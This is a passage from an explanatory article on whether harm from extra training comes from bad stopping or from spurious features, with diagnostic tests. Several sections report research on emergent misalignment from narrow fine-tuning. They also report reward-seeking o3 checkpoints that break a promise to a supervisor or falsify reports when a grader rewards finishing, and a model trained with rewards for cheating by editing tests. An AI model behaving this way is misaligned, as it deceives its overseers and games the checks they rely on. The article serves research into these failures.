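The early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to the secure-code model than to the fully trained one. When instructions mentioned secure or insecure code, the secure-code model showed more misalignment (60% to 64%) than the early checkpoint (36% to 45%). Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment from forming in this model.

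The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B, by contrast, was almost as easy to provoke as the fully trained model, although it had looked safe on the ordinary test. This suggests it had already learned much of the broad rule and that early stopping only hid it. Bad stopping alone therefore explains the harm reasonably well for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-235B.

### Preventing the harm without stopping early

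Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, took a different approach, which was to keep the training and block the features that carry the harm. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to give bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, to find out which features mattered:

1. They compared the original model with a misaligned version and kept the features whose activity had changed most.
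2. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether misalignment appeared, and reversed the change in the misaligned model to see whether it went away.
3. They selected the 20 features that controlled misalignment best without making the text incoherent.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that becomes more active in misaligned models, the term is

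λ × max(0, activity now − activity in the original model)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that become less active, the sign of the difference is reversed. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model can otherwise learn as usual.

After one pass over 5,900 examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 40% of the time. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A weaker penalty gave a better balance, reducing misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%, averaged over six kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and insecure code. It worked for all six even though the features came from the financial data alone.

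The penalty prevented the harm without shortening training, so stopping early isn't the only way to prevent it. The results also suggest that the harm depends on particular features that the narrow task doesn't need, as we would expect if the model had learned an unnecessarily broad rule.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes, however, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. To test whether the layers after the blocked one were responsible, they froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. Replacing the blocked layer's activity with the original model's did remove it, so the harmful signal must already have been present at that layer, in features the penalty didn't cover. They searched again and found more such features, and blocking these along with the original set kept misalignment consistently lower.

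The harm returned with longer training, so training time matters. But for any given length of training, the amount of misalignment depended on which features the model could use, which stopping alone can't explain. A simpler reading is that fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards anything that lowers the loss, so blocking one way of learning the broad rule only delays when the model learns it. The extra passes repeated the same examples, so ordinary overfitting may also have contributed.

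### How a wrong rule can appear late

A model can learn a wrong rule from the first step of training but show no harm until near the end. As an invented example, suppose n measures how strongly a narrow rule makes the model write insecure code, and b measures how strongly a broad rule about acting harmfully does so. Both start at zero, and training pushes n + b towards 1. Only b affects the model's answers to unrelated questions, which start to become harmful when b rises above 0.45.

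If both rules grow at the same rate, b is always half of the total. If the training data are closer to the unrelated questions, the broad rule may grow faster. The last column assumes it grows three times as fast as the narrow rule.

| Task learned (n + b) | b, equal growth | b, three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

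If the wrong rule grows at the same rate as performance on the task, a developer can stop at 90% of the task and see no harm, as in most of the insecure code runs. If it grows faster, the developer has to stop at 60%, which is closer to the medical runs. But in both cases the model learns the wrong rule in a fixed proportion from the start, and stopping early works only because a weak version of the rule has no visible effect.

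The example also fits the other results for Qwen3-235B and Llama. If a hostile instruction lowers b's threshold for causing harm from 0.45 to 0.20, the checkpoint at 90% of the task is no longer safe. A penalty on b would make the model learn the task through n instead, without changing the length of training.

The example fits DeepSeek-V3.1 less well. In the example, b stops growing once the model has learned the task, but with one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached its final task score by step 8 and became misaligned afterwards. The score may have levelled off while the training loss was still falling. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this possibility. In most of its experiments, including one with risky financial advice, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

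Schreiber and Goldstein prefer another explanation, in which the model first learns the narrow task and further updates then affect related behaviour. This fits the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1, which resisted hostile instructions well. Models need not all follow the same course, and these two models seem to have differed.

### Early stopping with a wrong reward

In reinforcement learning, we can study early stopping in cases where we know the target is wrong. A model tries actions and receives a numerical reward, calculated by a formula that stands in for what the developer wants. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this proxy reward differs from the true one. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

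The researchers generated many small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid, and gave each a random true reward. They mixed in a second random reward to make proxies that were wrong to different degrees, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued.

They explain this geometrically. We can describe any way of behaving by how often it leads to each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with flat boundaries. Each reward is a direction in that space, and the angle θ between the proxy and true rewards measures how wrong the proxy is. At first, behaviour can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is less than 90°. Once it reaches a boundary, it has to move along that boundary, which may raise the proxy reward while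 lowering the true one.

Let φ be the angle between the slide and the proxy's direction, and scale both rewards to length 1. Moving one unit then raises the proxy reward by cos φ. The true reward changes by at least cos(φ + θ), which is negative if φ + θ is more than 90°, or in other words if cos φ is less than sin θ. This gives the stopping rule:

stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ

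Suppose θ is 30°, so that sin θ is 0.5. If a slide gains 0.9 of proxy reward per unit, the true reward rises by at least 0.56 and optimisation should continue. If the next slide gains only 0.4, the true reward could fall by 0.11 per unit, so optimisation should stop under the rule. But the true reward could also rise by as much as 0.80, because θ alone doesn't determine which side of the proxy it lies on.

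Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents the true reward from falling, and it did so in all their experiments. But its caution meant giving up, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem.

Early stopping provably prevents the harm here, but the harm comes from a wrong reward. If the reward were right, θ would be zero and there would be no reason to stop while the reward was still rising. The guarantee also depends on knowing an upper limit on θ, and a developer who sets that limit too low may do as badly as one who never stops. To stop safely, the developer therefore still has to examine the reward and learn roughly how wrong it is.

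These experiments used small problems with exact solutions and varied the strength of optimisation rather than the number of examples, so they don't show that emergent misalignment has the same geometry. But they are a clear counterexample to inferring the cause of a harm from what prevents it. The relationship between stopping and spurious features differs in other cases. Catastrophic overtraining can make an earlier checkpoint better without any spurious feature, while under statistical skew an earlier checkpoint relies more on the spurious feature.

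### Later checkpoints that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning for large language models often uses a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that follows the grader's criteria gives the same answers as one that follows the developers' wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this problem to the coin game and the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, and look for a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

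They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

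| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was almost always honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise more often under those conditions, so a test there would have made the late checkpoint look better. The difference in the model's behavior between the two sets of documents also grew in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

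Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence increased as training continued. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the difference changed little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

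A developer who went back to the early checkpoint would get a model that depends less on the grader, but would lose any abilities it gained later. The early checkpoint also showed some of this tendency, so stopping there would only reduce the problem. Højmark and colleagues think the tendency grows because following the grader is a general strategy that earns high rewards on many tasks.

What the training rewards also matters. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks that rewarded it even if it cheated by editing the tests. On a set of short programming problems, the grader's preference shifted the model's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it.

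The evidence on o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. If the result holds more widely, the usual remedy for a wrong feature will be hard to apply. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because going to the end of those levels no longer earned a reward. Researchers can't do the same with a grader, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on every training example, however varied.

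## Which tests tell bad stopping from wrong features?

Suppose the developer doubles the training set of cow and camel photographs from 8,000 to 16,000, and the new model does worse on at least some test photographs. The eight tests below, run in order, can narrow down the cause, though no single test identifies it. The first three need only more computing time. Most of the later ones need new photographs or some idea of which feature is misleading.

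### Step 1: Repeat the runs with several seeds

A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, so a decline between two single runs may be luck. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With five runs at each dataset size, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A 2-point decline is therefore weak evidence of a real effect with single runs, but fairly strong evidence with five runs at each size.

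In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging models. With seed variation of 1%, differences of less than about 3 percentage points were unreliable. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because it gives a more precise score for each trained model but doesn't show how other training runs would have scored.

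The developer should also score every run on data that differs from the training data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings. On new recordings from the same source, the runs' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from another collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the same-source recordings did worst. Training longer didn't help, since after three passes instead of one, the runs differed even more in how unequally they treated different groups of speakers.

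When runs give similar results on same-source data but different results on shifted data, the training data don't determine which rule the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports this pattern in image, language and medical models. If every run gets worse by the same amount on the shifted data, the models probably all depend on something that differs between the two sources. Neither result shows which feature the models use.

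### Step 2: Retune at every dataset size

The developer now tunes the number of training steps and the regularisation strength separately at 8,000 and 16,000 photographs, with the same number of attempts at each size. If same-source accuracy no longer declines, the old settings caused the decline. A decline from double descent would also disappear in the linear models for which Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best penalty prevents it. If the decline remains, the search may have missed the best settings, or this may be one of the cases where extra data do harm at every stopping point.

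For this test, the developer should tune for same-source accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. An earlier checkpoint may do better on cows on sand only because the model hadn't yet learned to rely on the ground, so the improvement wouldn't show that bad stopping was the cause.

### Step 3: Train well past the first rise

A rise in validation error may be temporary, and the only way to find out is to keep training. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three simple networks on CIFAR-10 after giving 30% of the training images wrong labels. In the largest network, test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 and then fell. In the smallest, it rose and did not come back down within a million epochs. In the middle one, it did not rise. A developer who stopped at epoch 5,000 couldn't have told the largest network's temporary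 rise from the smallest network's lasting one.

If further training brings the error below its first minimum, the original run stopped too soon. If the error falls again but stays above that minimum, the earlier checkpoint is still better. If it never falls, the developer learns only that any second descent needs even more training. None of these results rules out a spurious feature, which can also take effect late, as in Monin's experiment with a coloured pixel.

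The saved checkpoints can also show which examples the model has forgotten. *Forget Me Not* (2025) measures the "forget fraction", the share of test examples that a model gets right at some epoch but wrong at the end of training. It finds forgotten examples even when overall accuracy rises throughout training. If the forgotten photographs are mostly cows on sand, the developer has reason to suspect that the model relies on the ground to recognize cows. Ordinary overfitting should spread the forgotten photographs more evenly across backgrounds.

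### Step 4: Correct the labels

Suppose the developer rechecks 400 random training photographs and finds 20 wrong labels, an error rate of about 5%. The developer can then correct the labels in both training sets and repeat the comparison. If the decline shrinks, label noise contributed to it. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments, ResNet18 showed no double descent on CIFAR-10 when all the labels were clean. If the decline remains, it could still be double descent, since OpenAI's translation models showed a peak without any added noise.

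A developer can save time by rechecking only the photographs whose labels contradict the model's predictions. But if the model relies on the ground, many of these will be correctly labelled cows on sand. Deleting them without looking will remove exceptions to the spurious correlation and strengthen it.

### Step 5: Score each subgroup and a shifted test set

The table shows invented results for four possible causes, as percentage accuracy averaged over several seeds. "Same source" means test photographs from the original collection, and the worst group is cows on sand. The developer had already tuned the settings for 8,000 photographs, so retuning changes nothing at that size.

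| Cause | Test photographs | 8,000 | 16,000, old settings | 16,000, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad stopping | Same source | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| Bad stopping | Cows on sand | 80 | 74 | 83 |
| Wrong feature | Same source | 92 | 95 | 96 |
| Wrong feature | Cows on sand | 80 | 62 | 61 |
| Both | Same source | 92 | 88 | 95 |
| Both | Cows on sand | 80 | 52 | 64 |
| Neither | Same source | 92 | 88 | 88 |
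| Neither | Cows on sand | 80 | 76 | 76 |

If bad stopping is the only cause, retuning restores both scores. If the model has learned the wrong feature, same-source accuracy rises while accuracy on cows on sand falls, and retuning makes little difference to either. When both causes are present, retuning restores same-source accuracy but recovers only 12 of the 28 points lost on cows on sand. Bad stopping doesn't explain the other 16. If both scores fall and retuning restores neither, the model may be too simple for the task, or some labels may be much noisier than others.

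Real results are harder to interpret because the worst group is usually small. A random test set of 1,000 photographs would include about 25 of cows on sand. A fall from 80% to 62% would mean four or five more mistakes, and the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. With 400 such photographs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the developer should collect more of them before drawing conclusions. Cows on snow again help show whether rarity alone explains the low score.

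A shifted test set, such as photographs from the farm in dry country, is useful when nobody has recorded the background of each photograph. However, the farm may differ in other ways, such as having a worse camera. If the model does just as badly on photographs taken with the same camera in a green field, the sandy background isn't the main problem.

### Step 6: Add equal amounts of same-source and new-source data

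If the extra 8,000 photographs came from a travel company, the dataset's size and make-up changed together. To separate the two effects, the developer trains two models, tuning each separately. One uses the original 8,000 photographs plus 8,000 more from the original source, and the other uses the original 8,000 plus the travel company's. If both do worse than a model trained on the original 8,000 alone, the new source isn't needed to explain the decline. If only the second does worse, something about the travel company's photographs is responsible.

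The decline needn't come from a spurious correlation. The company may label animals differently or photograph them from further away, and the decline in the mammography experiment had several possible causes of this kind. To test for a spurious correlation, the developer can train a third model on 8,000 of the company's photographs, chosen so that cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and sand. If this removes the decline, the link between animal and ground was probably the cause. The developer can't run this version of the test if the company has no photographs of cows on sand.

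### Step 7: Remove or swap the suspected feature

The most direct test changes the background and keeps the animal the same. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto pictures of land or water. They trained networks on versions in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested them with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

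| Training images with a matching background | Usual test backgrounds | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well against a grey background. The second and third had learned what the birds looked like, but a misleading background often outweighed the bird's appearance in their predictions.

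However, removing a feature can create a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues describe images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. When they blacked out the digit, a network could still have used the top half, because an empty space looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels. Swapping avoids this problem by replacing one natural background with another. It is also a harder test. In an experiment with nine broad classes of photographs, a network was right 92% of the time when objects stood on black but 86% on random backgrounds from other photographs.

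If swapping grass for sand changes many answers, the model relies on the ground. If it changes few, the model may still rely on something else the developer didn't swap.

### Step 8: Retrain the last layer

A model that relies on the ground may never have learned the animal's shape, or it may have learned the shape and given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining can often distinguish these cases. In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds them up with different weights. Suppose one feature is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and another is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the last layer gives shape a weight of 1 and ground a weight of 2, a cow on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1 and gets the label "camel". Setting the ground's weight to zero corrects the label without changing the features.

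Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
4. Train a new last layer on this set and measure worst-group accuracy on test data.

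The table shows their original results, in per cent.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 55.6 | 70.1 |

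This was about as good as the leading method of the time, which needed a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training often learns the core feature well enough, and that the problem is mainly in the last layer.

A good result on this test may reflect features the network already had before it trained on the developer's data, so the developer should run the test on the starting network too. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to a network trained on ordinary photographs but never on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for the same network after training on Waterbirds.

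Izmailov and colleagues also found that with several methods that give extra weight to rare groups or classes, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, and early stopping prevented this. But after last-layer retraining, the early and late checkpoints did about equally well. Longer training had changed how much weight the features received but had done little damage to the core features. In such cases a developer could stop earlier or keep the final model and retrain its last layer.

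Earlier studies had reported gains even when the retraining set was as unbalanced as the original data, which would make a gain hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested these reports by holding the amount of data constant and varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data.

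Refitting the last layer on an unbalanced set is a useful control. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fit a new, regularised last layer to the model's own training data and compare its accuracy with the original's. If the new layer does better, the old one was making poor use of the features. But the new layer is trained on data with the same spurious correlation, so we wouldn't expect it to stop relying on the ground. If this control restores accuracy, the last layer was probably overfitted or undertrained, which suggests bad stopping. If only the balanced set helps, the wrong feature is the better explanation.

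A poor result after retraining is also ambiguous. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested images that combined a digit with a photograph, where the digit matched the label perfectly in training. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% baseline. But the network told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, so it had learned the broad categories but had trouble within them. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training can make the core features worse when they are noisier than the spurious ones. The starting network might then do better on the test than the trained one.

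A large gain from retraining the last layer doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Heat maps showed that the patches still influenced some predictions. Some of the network's features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so no choice of last-layer weights can separate the two.

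### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Scoring subgroups and balancing a retraining set both require knowing which examples are exceptions. Kumar's blurring method, described earlier, finds many of them without group labels or a chosen stopping epoch. The idea is that the model uses one shared rule for the common examples but memorises the exceptions one at a time, so a small disturbance is more likely to change its answer on an exception.

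Kumar splits each class into images whose predicted label changes under blurring and images whose label doesn't, then retrains the model from its original starting point, sampling equally from each part. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. The method flagged 462 of the 4,795 training images, and 169 of these (37%) were real exceptions, compared with 5% of the whole set. A developer diagnosing the model could therefore look through the flagged images instead of the whole set.

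The result comes from a single run, with no comparison against other methods. The starting accuracy of 57.3% is also well below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from ordinary training with the same kind of network, so some of the gain may come from a weak starting point. A prediction can also be fragile because the model had to memorise an image with a wrong label, or because blurring hid a small bird.

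### Choosing a model when the validation set is biased too

For validation sets that share the training data's spurious correlation, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, replace validation accuracy with a measure they call feedback accuracy. A generative model edits each validation image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, then judges whether the edit changed the feature that should decide the label:

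feedback accuracy = edits the teacher accepts / all edits

The teacher accepts an edit if the classifier switches from "camel" to "cow" because the animal loses its hump, and rejects it if the classifier switches because sand turns to grass. A classifier with 30 accepted edits out of 100 has a feedback accuracy of 30%, whatever its validation accuracy. The method also edits the training images this way and adds the rejected edits to the training set with their correct labels, so a camel moved onto grass becomes a new training example. Bender and colleagues measure feedback accuracy again after each round of retraining, and at the end they use it to choose which version to keep.

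They report accuracy averaged over the four groups, which can hide one weak group. The average rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the bright and dark squares described earlier, from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue images with and without cancer, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on images of follicles from rat ovaries. Another method reached 81.3% on the tissue images, but it had correct group labels, which this method doesn't need.

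Most of these results depended on a teacher model trained on extra data without the spurious correlation, which a developer wouldn't normally have. In a test on the squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while random feedback reduced it to guessing. The choice of image editor matters just as much, since accuracy on the tissue images stayed at 55.3% with one alternative editor but fell to 48.4% and 50.8% with two others.

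### When nobody suspects the feature

The developer in the example knows to check the ground, but in practice the misleading feature could be a scanner setting or a slight blur, with no obvious subgroup to score or feature to swap. Developers often turn to explanation methods, such as heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such methods on models they had trained to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

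In one study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use, and only one group was told about possible spurious signals. None of the explanation methods helped the people who hadn't been told. Only one method helped those who had, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it can't find a feature nobody has thought of. Heat maps also gave false alarms for models that didn't use the spurious signal.

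Another approach is to search automatically for groups of examples on which a model fails. *CB-SLICE* (2026) is one such method. Its tests check whether the ten images most typical of each discovered group belong to a failing group the researchers already knew about. Zhang et al. (2025) point out in *GH-ESD* that the usual benchmarks for these methods contain simplified correlations, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Success on them is only weak evidence that a search would find a subtle cue in real data. Someone would also still have to work out what the images in a group have in common.

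A developer can repeat runs with several seeds, test on shifted data and add equal amounts of data from two sources without first suspecting a particular cue. These tests can show that something differs between the sources, which tells the developer where to start looking. They fail when every available source contains the same cue. For example, the network that relied on chest drains could do well on X-rays from a new hospital and still miss untreated patients.
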